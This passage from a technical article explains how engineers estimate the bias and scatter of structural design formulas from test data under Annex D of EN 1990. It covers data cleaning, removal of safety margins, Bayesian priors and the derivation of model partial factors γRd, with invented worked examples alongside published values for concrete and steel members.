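To find them, the analyst compares the bending moment at failure with the calculated bending resistance. The 2020 DAfStb edition revised this check to include the steel on the compressed side of the beam. Ignoring that steel underestimates the bending resistance, so the earlier check could have rejected some genuine shear failures.

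The check can also bias the data. If two beams of the same design are close to the limit, the one with unusually high shear strength may fail in bending and be excluded, while the weaker one is kept. The remaining ratios are then too low on average, which is safe, but they also vary too little, which is unsafe. Laboratories usually avoid the problem by using a lot of longitudinal steel, but this can make the specimens unrepresentative of actual designs. Most of the specimens in *Database of Shear Experiments on Steel Fiber Reinforced Concrete Beams without Stirrups*, which covers concrete mixed with steel fibres, are small and have far more longitudinal steel than actual designs.

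Analysts also remove outliers and specimens outside the scope of the code, and these decisions leave more room for judgement. Sýkora and colleagues write that they excluded seven beams with 820 N/mm² steel because the Eurocode rules cover 400 to 600 N/mm², although their results still cover 200 beams. Krejsa and colleagues kept all 97 specimens outside that range because they had little effect on the ratios.

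Both papers checked for outliers with Grubbs' test, which flags a value too far from the rest to be plausible. It removed none of the 200 beams for the Eurocode formula and one for the fib formulas, so a beam is an outlier only in relation to a particular formula. The test does not identify the cause, which may be a slipped gauge or something the formula leaves out. Under Annex D, engineers should look for an explanation and consider further tests or a change to the formula. Deleting an unexplained low ratio is the most dangerous choice, because low ratios are the evidence that a formula can be unsafe.

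### Removing the safety margins and inserting measured values

A code formula normally contains safety margins, and the analyst has to take them out before calculating a ratio. For the first-generation shear formula, that means dropping the partial factor of 1.5 and replacing the characteristic concrete strength with the measured one. Suppose the beam with 1,500 mm² of steel fails in shear at 155 kN, and that its concrete was specified with a characteristic strength of 30 N/mm² but measured 38:

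| Values in the formula | Predicted strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Measured concrete strength, no partial factor | 148 kN | 1.05 |
| Characteristic concrete strength, no partial factor | 137 kN | 1.13 |
| Characteristic concrete strength, partial factor of 1.5 | 91 kN | 1.70 |

Only the first ratio describes the error of the formula.

A mistake of this kind may explain an odd result in *Assessment of Model Uncertainties in the Analysis of Reinforced Concrete Structures*. Sýkora, Červenka and Holický list three studies of this shear formula there, with mean ratios of 1.75, 1.02 and 0.94, and say that the 1.75 needs clarification. A partial factor of 1.5 left in the formula would account for most of the difference, since 1.75 divided by 1.5 is 1.17. It would not account for that study's larger scatter, because multiplying every ratio by the same number leaves the coefficient of variation,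 V, unchanged. The study has a V of 0.33, against 0.22 and 0.13 for the others. It may include a wider variety of beams, since it has 718 tests, against 193 and 184. The study with the lowest scatter left out beams with a shear span below 2.9 times the effective depth.

Using nominal strengths distorts the ratios more for steel, because bending resistance is proportional to the yield strength rather than to its cube root. In the steel beam at the start, the mean yield strength was 262 N/mm² and the characteristic value 221 N/mm². If the formula were perfect, a beam of average steel would have a ratio of 1.00 with the measured strength and 1.19 with the characteristic strength. With the characteristic strength, the ratio would also vary between beams as their steel varied, with a V of about 0.10. A designer who also applied γm would allow for the variation of the steel twice. The apparent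 bias of 1.19 is just as misleading, since it comes from the extra strength of the steel and not from the formula.

Measured values also need a common basis. Laboratories test concrete in cubes and cylinders of different sizes, and a cube gives a higher strength than a cylinder of the same concrete. This is one reason the ACI-DAfStb group agreed on conversion factors.

Some formulas leave a choice to the user, so the analyst needs a fixed rule for making it. For beams with stirrups, the Eurocode lets the designer choose, within limits, the angle of the diagonal compression in the concrete. Krejsa and colleagues take the angle that gives the highest resistance. An analyst who always assumed 45° would predict strengths as low as 40% of theirs, and the ratios would be up to 2.5 times as high.

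Even the averaging method can change the result. For the same 200 beams and the same Eurocode formula, Sýkora, Holický and Krejsa report a mean ratio of 1.32, while Krejsa and colleagues later give 1.63. A plain average over the beams agrees with 1.63 but not with 1.32, probably because the earlier paper uses the method in Annex D, which fits a line through the results and gives strong beams more weight.

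Neither figure shows how the ratio varies with stirrup reinforcement, which matters more. In the earlier paper, the mean ratio is 1.56 for the 147 beams with the weakest stirrup reinforcement, 1.25 for the 45 in the middle and 0.76 for the eight with the strongest. The formula seems unsafe for beams with heavy stirrup reinforcement, but eight tests are too few to be sure.

### Test errors inside the ratio

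A ratio different from 1 does not prove that the formula is wrong, because the measured strength has errors too. Nadolski and Sykora divide the influences on a ratio into five groups:

| Influence | Examples | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Test setup | Accuracy of gauges, friction, supports, loading speed | Laboratory |
| Identification of resistance | Maximum load, strain or deflection | Laboratory |
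| Simplifications | Idealised supports, neglected hardening of steel, lack of straightness | Calculation |
| Input data | Residual stresses or internal dimensions that nobody measured | Calculation |
| Analyst's options | Type and size of finite elements | Calculation |

The ratio combines all five. Suppose the formula correctly predicts a beam's true strength of 200 kN·m. If friction in the supports lets the beam carry 4% more in the test, the ratio is 1.04 and the formula appears slightly conservative. A constant test error shifts the mean ratio and a varying one adds scatter, as errors in the formula do.

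Published figures for the bending of steel beams show how much the scatter can depend on the tests. In the series with the 6° limit, the researchers tried to minimise test errors, and V was 0.023 for beams that could not buckle and 0.032 for those with partial restraint. A Canadian collection covering 80 years, which did not separate rolled from welded beams, gave a V of 0.11. Not all of this difference is test error, because the beams differed as well, but taking 0.11 as the error of the bending formula would probably overestimate that error. Analysts can subtract an estimate of test error from the scatter. Nadolski and Sykora do not, because they assume that test error is small for steel.

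How a beam is loaded can affect the ratio more than the accuracy of the gauges does. In 33 tests with a uniform bending moment, the mean ratio was 1.02 and V was 0.06. In 43 tests where the moment varied along the beam, they were 1.24 and 0.10. Nadolski and Sykora suggest that the formula underestimates how plastic deformation develops when the moment varies. Pooling the two sets would give a mean of about 1.14 and a V of about 0.13, which fit neither set. A designer who applied the pooled mean to a beam under uniform moment would overestimate its strength by about 12%.

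### Laboratory specimens and real structures

Even a well-run test gives a ratio only for a laboratory specimen. Nadolski and Sykora list the differences that may matter in a real structure: the quality of the work on site, the supports and joints, the combination of loads and deterioration over time. An analyst can allow for these by changing the mean of the ratios or increasing their scatter. Nadolski and Sykora say this usually takes expert judgement, because a general figure is hardly possible. They also warn against counting an effect twice, for example when another factor already covers quality control. Annex D similarly says that the calculation model has to cover the duration of loading and the size of the member if the tests do not cover them sufficiently.

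For shear, the typical specimen is a narrow beam on two supports under one or two point loads. Floors and bridge decks are often wide, continue over several supports and carry loads spread over their area. In *One-way shear strength of wide reinforced concrete members without stirrups*, de Sousa, Lantsoght and El Debs note that most formulas for wide members rely on tests of simply supported beams, which may not represent slabs. A formula can still be safe despite this difference. According to DAfStb, engineers commonly expect beams and slabs to carry more shear near an intermediate support than simply supported ones, but had no database to prove it. The 2020 edition of the DAfStb collection adds tests for this case. Only 54 of the 946 tests in its main set use distributed loads.

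## Estimating the bias and scatter of a formula

The bias μθ and the coefficient of variation Vθ summarise a clean set of test-to-prediction ratios. Annex D of EN 1990 contains the standard Eurocode method for estimating them. The September 2020 draft of EN 1990 divides the method into seven steps. Steps 1 to 5 deal with the error of the formula, while steps 6 and 7 add the variation of materials and dimensions. Annex D is still informative in BSI's 2026 edition, so each country can decide whether to apply it.

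The method assumes enough tests, measurements of every relevant property, and inputs that vary independently and each have a normal or lognormal distribution. The inputs may not be independent. *Comparative Review of Possible Alternatives for Performing Safety Assessment of Design Rules* (Tankova, 2014) examines one exception in steel, the correlation between yield strength and plate thickness. Correlation matters mainly in steps 6 and 7, because the earlier steps use each specimen's measured values.

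### Steps 1 to 4 on eight tests

Step 1 is to write the resistance function, rt = grt(X), where rt is the theoretical resistance and X stands for the inputs. The function should include every input that affects the resistance at the relevant limit state.

In step 2, the analyst puts the measured inputs of each specimen into the function and plots the tested strength re against the prediction rt. If the formula were exact and complete, every point would lie on the 45° line. (The annex writes this angle as θ = π/4, but this θ is not the model uncertainty.) Points above the line are specimens stronger than predicted. If the points drift consistently away from the line, the analyst looks for the cause in the test procedure and the formula.

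The following eight tests are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Predicted, rt (kN) | Tested, re (kN) | Ratio re/rt | ln(ratio) | δ | Weight in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1.10 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 1.4% |
| 150 | 142.5 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.864 | 3.2% |
| 200 | 240 | 1.20 | 0.182 | 1.091 | 5.6% |
| 250 | 262.5 | 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.955 | 8.8% |
| 300 | 270 | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.818 | 12.7% |
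| 350 | 402.5 | 1.15 | 0.140 | 1.045 | 17.3% |
| 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.909 | 22.5% |
| 450 | 562.5 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 1.136 | 28.5% |

Step 3 expresses the real strength as

r = b rt δ

where b is a constant correction and δ is an error term that differs from one specimen to the next. The constant b is the slope of the line through the origin that fits the plotted points best, in the sense that it minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances, Σ(re − b rt)². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

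b = Σ(re rt) / Σ(rt²)

For the eight tests, the products of tested and predicted strength add up to 781,000 and the squares of the predictions add up to 710,000, so b is 781,000/710,000 = 1.10.

Step 4 measures the scatter around that line. The error term of each specimen is its tested strength divided by b times its prediction, which gives the values of δ in the table. The analyst takes their natural logarithms, Δ = ln δ, and calculates the mean and the variance s² of these logarithms, dividing by n − 1 for n tests. Here the mean is −0.029 and s² is 0.0132. The coefficient of variation is then

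Vδ = √(exp(s²) − 1) = 0.115

Logarithms suit an error that multiplies the prediction. The logarithms of the ratios for a specimen with twice the predicted strength and one with half of it are equally far from zero, whereas the ratios themselves, 2 and 0.5, are not equally far from 1. If δ is lognormal, the formula for Vδ relates the variance of the logarithms to the coefficient of variation exactly. With scatter this small, using logarithms makes little difference, and dividing the ordinary standard deviation of the ratios by their mean gives 0.114.

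The value of b does not affect Vδ, because dividing every ratio by 1.10 subtracts 0.095 from every logarithm and leaves their spread unchanged. Skipping step 3 and using the ratios themselves gives a mean logarithm of 0.067 instead of −0.029, but the same Vδ of 0.115. In this case, Vδ can be used directly as the estimate of Vθ.

### Why b differs from the mean ratio

The plain average of the eight ratios is 1.075. The factor b is also an average of these ratios, but it weights each one by the square of its prediction, which gives 1.10. The strongest specimen counts about 20 times as much as the weakest, and the three strongest supply 68% of the total weight. The strongest specimen also has the highest ratio, which pulls b up. If the 450 kN specimen (1.25) and the 100 kN specimen (1.10) swapped ratios, b would fall to 1.06, but the mean ratio and Vδ would stay the same.

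Because the error term δ is a multiplier, the error in kilonewtons grows with the strength, and equal weights give a more precise estimate than squared weights. The b of these eight tests is then only about as precise as a plain average of five tests. Squared weights make sense if the error is about the same number of kilonewtons for weak and strong members.

The difference also affects the design strength, because the later steps of Annex D correct the mean strength by b and treat δ as if it averaged 1. In the example, δ averages 0.977, so the procedure overstates the mean strength by a little over 2%. The mean of Δ would show this error, but the annex uses that mean only to calculate the variance. The error can also be on the safe side, as it was for the 200 beams with stirrups, where b was far below the mean ratio because the strongest beams had the lowest ratios.

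Calculating both numbers is a quick, useful check, and the analyst can report either one as the bias when they are close. If they are far apart, the ratio probably changes with strength, and neither number describes the formula well.

### Checking for trends

Step 5 checks whether the tests fit the assumptions behind the formula. The annex treats excessive scatter mainly as an economic problem, because it leads to low design strengths. It can also be a safety problem, because a formula that is 20% conservative for one kind of member and 10% unsafe for another can still have a mean ratio that looks safe.

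Nadolski and Sykora recommend regressing θ on the individual inputs. In their view, a formula captures the essential behaviour if the scatter of θ is suitably small or if θ does not depend on the inputs. The analyst plots θ against concrete strength, depth, amount of reinforcement and slenderness in turn. The formula allows correctly for an input if the points show no slope.

For the eight invented tests, a straight line fitted to the ratios rises by 0.024 for every 100 kN of predicted strength. The correlation is 0.24. A correlation at least this strong would occur more than half the time in eight tests with no real trend, so the analyst has no good reason to correct the formula.

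The choice of horizontal axis can create a false trend. Plotting the same eight ratios against the tested strength doubles the correlation to 0.47, because a specimen that happens to be strong has both a high strength and a high ratio. Measurement errors in an input can create a false trend in the opposite direction. If the concrete cylinder tests happen to give strengths 10% too high, the prediction goes up and the ratio comes down, so the formula appears to get less safe as concrete gets stronger.

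A real trend of that kind appears in tests on concrete columns. In his doctoral thesis at EPFL, Moccia compared the first-generation Eurocode rules with 156 columns loaded off-centre, so they were bent as well as compressed. The ratio fell as the concrete got stronger. High-strength concrete is more brittle, and some parts of the cross-section are already losing strength while others are still reaching their peak. In the version that assumes a curved stress distribution, the Eurocode rules allowed for this by reducing the strain that the concrete can reach, but not the stress.

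Moccia then multiplied the concrete strength by a brittleness factor for concrete stronger than 30 N/mm². The factor is the cube root of the ratio of 30 to the strength in N/mm², so it reduces a strength of 60 N/mm² by about a fifth. This weakened the trend with concrete strength, but the formula was still rather conservative for ordinary concrete. It ignored the steel hoops around the column, which squeeze the concrete inside them and make it stronger. When he included that effect, the trend disappeared, leaving a mean ratio of 1.07 and a coefficient of variation of 0.117.

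He obtained nearly the same results with a simpler version that assumes a uniform stress over part of the section. Including the hoops removed the remaining trend but raised the coefficient of variation from 0.107 to 0.115. The version with the hoops is the better choice for design, despite its larger scatter, because its bias of 1.04 applies to weak and strong concrete alike.

Moccia also plotted the ratios against the amount of longitudinal steel, its yield strength and the eccentricity of the load, and found no particular trend. Several inputs need to be checked because they often vary together in a collection of tests. If the columns with the strongest concrete also have the most hoops, one error can mask another in a plot against concrete strength alone.

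### Splitting the tests into subsets

When a trend appears, Annex D allows the analyst either to add the missing influence to the formula, as Moccia did, or to divide the tests into subsets in which that influence is roughly constant and calculate b and Vδ for each.

Suppose that in the invented series the specimens with predictions of 100, 200, 350 and 450 kN had wide supports and the other four had narrow ones:

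| Tests | Mean ratio | b | Vδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.075 | 1.10 | 0.115 |
| Wide supports | 1.175 | 1.21 | 0.055 |
| Narrow supports | 0.975 | 0.98 | 0.066 |

The scatter falls by about half, and the formula turns out to be slightly unsafe for narrow supports, which the pooled figures hid.

However, an analyst can find such a split by accident. There are 35 ways to divide eight specimens into two groups of four, and only this one separates the four highest ratios from the four lowest, so a feature with no influence on strength has a 1 in 35 chance of producing it. If the analyst tries ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one produces the split is about one in four. A split is much more convincing if there is a physical reason for it, or if the analyst chose it before looking at the ratios.

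Small subsets also make the estimates less certain. Annex D normally includes a penalty for a small number of tests, but the analyst may base the penalty for each subset on the number of tests in the whole series. This is reasonable if the scatter within each subset is similar, as it is here. If one subset is much more scattered than the others, using the number of tests in the whole series overstates the precision of that subset's estimates.

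### When there are only a few tests

Eight tests give only rough estimates of bias and scatter, even before they are split into subsets. For the invented series, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 1.18 for the bias and from about 0.08 to 0.23 for the scatter. With only the first three specimens, the interval for the scatter would run from 0.06 to 0.74, which is too wide to be useful for design.

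According to Annex D, classical statistics cannot interpret one test or a very small number of tests, so the analyst needs extensive prior information and Bayesian methods. A Bayesian estimate starts with a probability distribution representing what engineers believed before the tests and updates it with the results. Analysts usually express the weight of the prior information as an equivalent number of tests.

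Suppose that earlier experience with similar members suggests a typical ratio of 1.00 with a scatter of 0.08. The analyst treats this as worth three tests for the average and six for the scatter. The first three invented specimens have ratios of 1.10, 0.95 and 1.20, with a mean logarithm of 0.075 and a scatter of 0.118. The updated mean logarithm is the weighted average of the two sources:

(3 × 0 + 3 × 0.075) / (3 + 3) = 0.038

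This corresponds to a typical ratio of 1.04. The updated scatter is 0.091, between the prior scatter and the test scatter. Its calculation combines those two values with a term for the difference between the prior and test averages, so a larger difference increases the scatter. To predict the next specimen, the analyst also has to allow for uncertainty in the updated average, which raises the scatter to about 0.098.

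The weight of the prior is a matter of judgement. *Probabilistic Models for Resistance Variables in fib Model Code 2020* (Sýkora, Botte and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the code's statistics for concrete structures might count as one to five tests for the mean and three to ten for the standard deviation. In the example, counting the prior as one test gives a typical ratio of 1.06, and counting it as five gives 1.03. With all eight specimens, the range narrows to between 1.04 and 1.06, because the tests outweigh the prior.

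The value of the prior matters more than its weight. Nadolski and Sykora report that different studies calibrating Eurocode factors adopted biases of 1.00, 1.10 and 1.15 for a generic steel member. Raising the prior from 1.00 to 1.15 would raise the typical ratio estimated from the three tests from 1.04 to 1.11. Many published values rest on judgement, as the 2016 paper *Assessment of Model Uncertainties for Structural Resistance* also warns, so an analyst who takes a prior from a table may be starting from a guess.

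Bayesian regression applies the same idea to the whole relation between the ratio and the inputs. The analyst assigns prior distributions to the bias, the slope against each input and the scatter, then uses the tests to update them together. A prior that puts each slope close to zero prevents a few odd specimens from producing a large false trend, but a consistent trend across many tests can still override it. JCSS recommends the method when there are few tests or when the inputs or results contain measurement errors. For example, the analyst can treat the true concrete strength of a beam as unknown and give it a distribution around the cylinder result, which reduces the false downward trend described earlier.

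Annex D also has a shortcut for one to three additional tests on a type of member that laboratories have already tested many times. The engineer multiplies the new result by a reduction factor that depends on the highest coefficient of variation of the resistance in the earlier tests. If that coefficient is 0.11, the characteristic resistance is 0.70 times the result of a single new test. With two or three new tests, it is 0.80 times their mean, provided that the highest and lowest results are within 10% of the mean.

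### Subtracting test error

If the errors of the tests are independent of those of the formula, their variances add, so an analyst who can estimate the test error can subtract it:

Vθ² = Vobserved² − Vtest²

Sýkora and colleagues describe such a correction for short concrete columns that fail by crushing. Tests on columns with cylinder strengths of up to 100 N/mm² gave a mean ratio of 1.02 and a coefficient of variation of 0.087. After allowing for typical variability in the tests and in the measured properties, they reduced the coefficient to 0.07. The test error they removed must have been about 0.05, since 0.087² − 0.07² is 0.052², or about a third of the original variance.

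Part of this error comes from the concrete. Technicians measure its strength on separate cylinders, and the concrete in the column is never quite the same. The conversion factor already covers this difference in design, and the draft Model Code gives it a coefficient of variation of 0.12. If θ also included the difference, designers would count it twice.

The correction is sensitive to the estimate of test error. With a test error of 0.03 instead of 0.05, Vθ for the columns would be 0.082, and with 0.07 it would be 0.052. Overestimating the test error makes the formula look better than it is, and an analyst cannot detect this from the ratios alone. The mean ratio needs a separate check, because subtracting variances does not correct for a gauge that always reads high.

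Correcting for test error matters much less for steel beams. If a bending formula has an observed scatter of 0.05 and the test error is 0.02, the corrected scatter is 0.046. This small difference supports Nadolski and Sykora's decision to leave test error in their figures, which is also the cautious choice.

### Published values for different members

Sýkora and colleagues recommend the concrete values below, and Nadolski and Sykora recommend the steel values. The pile values are back-calculated, as explained after the table.

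| Member and type of failure | Bias, μθ | Scatter, Vθ |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete beam, bending | 1.09 | 0.045 |
| Short concrete column, crushing | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Steel beam, plastic bending, uniform moment | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Steel beam, plastic bending, varying moment | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Steel beam, lateral buckling, rolled sections | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Steel column, buckling | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Pile, calculated from soil properties | 1.00 (assumed) | about 0.20 |
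| Pile, with a load test on the site | 1.00 (assumed) | about 0.11 |

The pile rows are calculated from the British model factors of 1.4 and 1.2, not from test data. The calculation assumes that the pile formula is right on average and that the factor is large enough to cover all but 5% of piles. The 1.4 then corresponds to a scatter of 0.20 and the 1.2 to 0.11. The committee may have meant the factors to cover more or less than that, so the figures only indicate the order of magnitude. They suggest that British practice treats a pile formula as several times less certain than the bending formula for a concrete beam.

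The concrete bending value comes from tests in which the calculated steel strain was about 1 to 1.5%. Both the bias and the scatter tend to rise with this strain. One likely reason is that reinforcing steel gains strength as it stretches further beyond yield. Heavily reinforced beams have lower steel strains, so their true bias may be less than 1.09. A designer who relied on the extra 9% could therefore overestimate their strength.

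For steel columns, researchers have reported at least 1,700 buckling tests, more than for any other failure of steel members. Published biases lie between about 1.1 and 1.2, and coefficients of variation between 0.1 and 0.2. Nadolski and Sykora recommend a bias of 1.15, in the middle of the published range, and a coefficient of variation of 0.10, at the bottom. The scatter remains uncertain despite the large number of tests, because it depends on which of the many shapes, steel grades and manufacturing processes the analyst pools.

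### One type of failure, several formulas

The table's bias of 1.10 for steel beams that buckle sideways depends on the formula used to predict their strength. In lateral buckling, the compressed side of a beam moves sideways and the beam twists before it reaches its full bending strength. Engineers have compared several formulas for this failure with tests, and the statistics differ widely from one formula to another. Eurocode 3, the European steel code, contains a general method and a special one for rolled sections and similar welded ones. AISC 360 is the American steel specification.

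| Formula | Beams | Mean ratio | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocode 3, general method | Rolled | 1.18–1.29 | 0.085–0.103 |
| Eurocode 3, special method | Rolled | 1.11–1.19 | 0.070–0.093 |
| Eurocode 3, general method | Welded | 1.19–1.31 | 0.168–0.213 |
| Eurocode 3, special method | Welded | 1.06–1.14 | 0.119–0.159 |
| AISC 360, uniform moment | 112 rolled | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| AISC 360, varying moment | 27 rolled | 1.16 | 0.12 |
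| AISC 360, uniform moment | 117 welded | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| AISC 360, varying moment | 28 welded | 1.13 | 0.11 |

The two Eurocode methods give the clearest comparison because the researchers checked both against the same 144 rolled and 71 welded beams, so only the formula differed. The special method has a lower bias and less scatter for both types of beam, though it had an advantage because most of the specimens met its conditions.

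Within each method, the range reflects the imperfection factor, which lowers the buckling curve to allow for residual stresses and beams that are not quite straight. Both the bias and the scatter rise with this factor and depend strongly on slenderness. The ratios vary most for beams of intermediate slenderness, which buckle after part of the steel has yielded. A single pair of values for all beams therefore hides a trend like the one in the concrete columns.

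The comparison with AISC 360 is less direct because the beams were different and the Eurocode figures do not separate uniform from varying moments. But most of the difference arises because Eurocode 3 sets its buckling curves at the 5% level, whereas the American code uses the mean. If the scatter is 0.085, a curve drawn exactly at the 5% level has a mean ratio of about 1.15, close to 1.18, the lower end of the range for the general method and rolled beams.

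Suppose a rolled beam under uniform moment buckles at 300 kN·m. With the mean ratios above, the American formula would typically predict about 303 kN·m and the general Eurocode method about 254 kN·m. Multiplying each prediction by the bias of its own formula gives about 300 kN·m. Multiplying the American prediction by the Eurocode bias of 1.18 would give 358 kN·m, which overestimates the beam's strength by 19%.

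Borrowing statistics from another code is safer where the formulas are the same. Nadolski and Sykora note that the rules for the strength of a steel cross-section in bending, tension or shear are nearly identical in different codes, except for thin plates that buckle locally, so values from one code can be used for another as a first approximation. For buckling of whole members, they call values inferred from another formula a crude approximation. The test results can still be reused, since a new formula only requires new predictions for the same specimens.

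## Turning bias and scatter into a factor

The bias μθ and the scatter Vθ describe the error of a formula, but a designer needs a single number to divide by. To calculate that number from μθ and Vθ, the analyst needs a probability distribution for θ, a target β and a sensitivity factor α.

### The design value of θ

Analysts usually give θ a lognormal distribution. Let m be the mean of ln θ and s its standard deviation. The design value θd is a deliberately unfavourable value, αβ standard deviations below the mean:

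ln θd = m − α β s

The design resistance is θd times the result of the formula. The Eurocode divides that result by γRd, so γRd is the reciprocal of θd:

γRd = 1/θd = exp(α β s − m)

The Eurocode values of 0.8 for α and 3.8 for β give αβ = 3.04, so the chance that θ falls below its design value is 0.12%, or about 1 in 850.

Published statistics normally give the mean and coefficient of variation of θ itself. The conversion is s = √ln(1 + Vθ²) and m = ln μθ − s²/2. When Vθ is no more than 0.20, s is nearly equal to Vθ and the term s²/2 is small enough to leave out, which gives the usual formula:

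γRd ≈ 1 / (μθ exp(−α β Vθ))

Jacinto, Santos and Neves (2020) derive both versions in *Calibration of partial safety factors using FORM*. For an unbiased formula with a scatter of 0.20, the short version gives a factor of 1.84 and the full version gives 1.86.

For the same scatter, γRd is larger than the material factor γm. A steel strength with a V of 0.10 has a γm of 1.15, while an unbiased formula with the same V needs a γRd of 1.36. γm is smaller because the characteristic strength of steel is already about 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, so γm covers only the remaining distance to the design value. The formula's result is used without any such reduction, so γRd has to cover the whole distance.

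### Dominant or accompanying error

The value of 0.8 for α applies to the resistance as a whole, so an analyst who gives γRd and γm separate values has to decide how to share it between them. Jacinto and colleagues list the standard values from ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, as 0.8 for the dominant resistance variable and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for each accompanying one. Annex C of the 2020 draft of EN 1990 applies the same factor of 0.4 to accompanying loads but gives none for resistances.

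The reduction makes sense because very weak material and a very unfavourable formula error seldom occur in the same member. With α = 0.32, αβ is 1.22, and about one member in nine has a θ below the design value.

The choice has a large effect on γRd. These values are for a β of 3.8:

| Bias, μθ | Scatter, Vθ | γRd, accompanying (α = 0.32) | γRd, dominant (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
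| 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.69 |

One of the accompanying factors is below 1, so it raises the calculated resistance. This is legitimate if the bias is real, because the formula then underestimates strength by more than enough to cover its scatter. Annex C allows γRd to account for the bias "when relevant". But a γRd below 1 depends entirely on the bias, so it is only as reliable as the tests used to estimate that bias.

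The standard values of α, 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for load, are approximations. The squares of exact sensitivity factors add up to 1, while the squares of these add up to 1.13, which is slightly cautious. The standard values apply only when the standard deviation of the load effect is between 0.16 and 7.6 times that of the resistance. Outside that range, Jacinto and colleagues use 1.0 for the variable with the larger standard deviation and 0.4 for the rest. A full water tank probably falls outside it, because the engineer knows the weight of the water almost exactly and nearly all the uncertainty is in the resistance.

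### The factor for the eight tests

The eight invented tests from the previous section have a mean logarithm m of 0.067 and a standard deviation s of 0.115. If the formula's error dominates the resistance, the factor is

γRd = exp(3.04 × 0.115 − 0.067) = 1.33

If it accompanies a larger uncertainty, the factor is

γRd = exp(1.22 × 0.115 − 0.067) = 1.08

A calculated resistance of 200 kN would therefore be reduced to 151 kN in one case and 186 kN in the other, before any allowance for the material. For the dominant case, the short formula gives a factor of 1.32 with the mean ratio of 1.075, and 1.29 with the least-squares factor b of 1.10.

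All these figures assume that the bias and scatter are known exactly. Annex D allows for the uncertainty of having only eight tests by replacing 3.04 with a larger number, the design fractile factor. This factor depends on the number of tests and on whether the engineer knows the scatter from earlier experience. For eight tests it is 3.27 if the scatter is known and 5.07 if it is not. The dominant factor rises from 1.33 to 1.36 in the first case and to 1.67 in the second.

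The two charges differ so much because the engineer is uncertain about different things. If the scatter is known, only the average is in doubt, and eight tests fix the average fairly well. If the scatter is unknown too, the eight specimens may have been unusually consistent by luck, and an underestimated scatter does great damage when the analyst multiplies it by 3 or more. Annex D allows for this with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. (Part of the step from 3.04 to 3.27 seems to be rounding. The draft's values for known scatter match a starting value of about 3.08, and starting from 3.04 would give 3.22.)

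If longer and shorter series had the same average and scatter as the eight tests, the factors would be:

| Number of tests | γRd, scatter known | γRd, scatter unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Twelve more tests would reduce the factor for unknown scatter from 1.67 to 1.42 and raise the design resistance by 18%. A manufacturer who sells thousands of identical brackets might well pay for the tests. For a one-off structure, finding earlier tests that establish the scatter is usually cheaper.

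The draft accepts either the coefficient of variation or a realistic upper bound on it as "known", and leaves engineers to judge which earlier tests are comparable. That judgement changes the factor by 23% here, so the engineer should record the reasons for it. When the scatter is known, the coefficient of variation from the earlier tests also replaces the one from the new tests. The table assumes that both are 0.115.

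### Steps 6 and 7 of Annex D

Steps 6 and 7 of Annex D go on from the formula's error to the resistance of the member as a whole.

In step 6, the analyst chooses a coefficient of variation for each input of the formula. Annex D allows the analyst to calculate these from the test specimens only if the specimens fully represent real structures. They usually don't, because a laboratory may cast all its beams from a few batches of concrete. The analyst therefore usually relies on prior knowledge, such as production records.

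In step 7, the analyst combines these values with the scatter of the formula. If the formula simply multiplies its inputs together, the combined coefficient of variation Vr follows from

Vr² = (Vδ² + 1)(VX1² + 1)(VX2² + 1)… − 1

For small values, this is practically the sum of the squares. For a more complicated formula, the analyst multiplies each input's standard deviation by the slope of the formula with respect to that input, calculated at the mean values. The factor of one third on the concrete terms in Annex A of the concrete Eurocode comes from this slope. Feiri and colleagues point out that the method is exact only for linear functions, and that two mathematically equivalent ways of writing the same check can give different values of β.

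The design resistance is then

rd = b grt(Xm) exp(−3.04 αrt Qrt − kd,n αδ Qδ − 0.5 Q²)

Here grt(Xm) is the formula's result for mean inputs, and kd,n is the design fractile factor for n tests. Qrt and Qδ are the standard deviations of the logarithm of resistance due to the inputs and to the formula's error, respectively, and Q is the square root of the sum of their squares. The weights αrt and αδ are Qrt/Q and Qδ/Q. For a characteristic resistance, 1.64 replaces 3.04 and a smaller factor replaces kd,n.

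Suppose the formula checked against the eight tests predicts 300 kN for a member with average properties, and V is 0.10 for the material and 0.05 for the dimensions. The mean resistance is 1.10 × 300 = 330 kN. Qrt is 0.112, Qδ is 0.115 and Q is 0.160, so the inputs and the formula contribute about equally to the scatter. With unlimited tests, the design resistance would be 200 kN. With eight tests it is 169 kN, because the formula in the draft always uses the factor for unknown scatter.

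The larger factor applies only to the formula's share of the scatter because the eight tests provide no information about the variation of steel or concrete, which the analyst takes from other sources. Using 5.07 for the whole scatter would give only 145 kN.

In *Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis*, Salehi (2019) applied Annex D to more than 100 tests on masonry shear walls, which resist sideways forces such as wind. For step 6, he averaged published scatter values for masonry strength, weighting each by how often the corresponding type of failure occurred. Cracking of the bricks or blocks caused 96 of the failures, so the average of 0.198 is almost the same as the value for their tensile strength. He also included the scatter of the vertical load, because a wall carrying more weight resists a larger sideways force.

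His γRd has a different definition from the one above. Salehi divides the characteristic resistance by the design resistance and by b, so his factor covers the distance from the 5% level to the design value. That is 3.04 − 1.64 = 1.40 standard deviations, less than half the distance from the mean. The table compares his results with the definition used here, for two methods in the German rules for masonry:

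| Method | b | Vδ | Salehi's γRd | γRd, accompanying | γRd, dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text of the German annex | 1.23 | 0.27 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.90 |
| Annex K | 1.14 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.79 |

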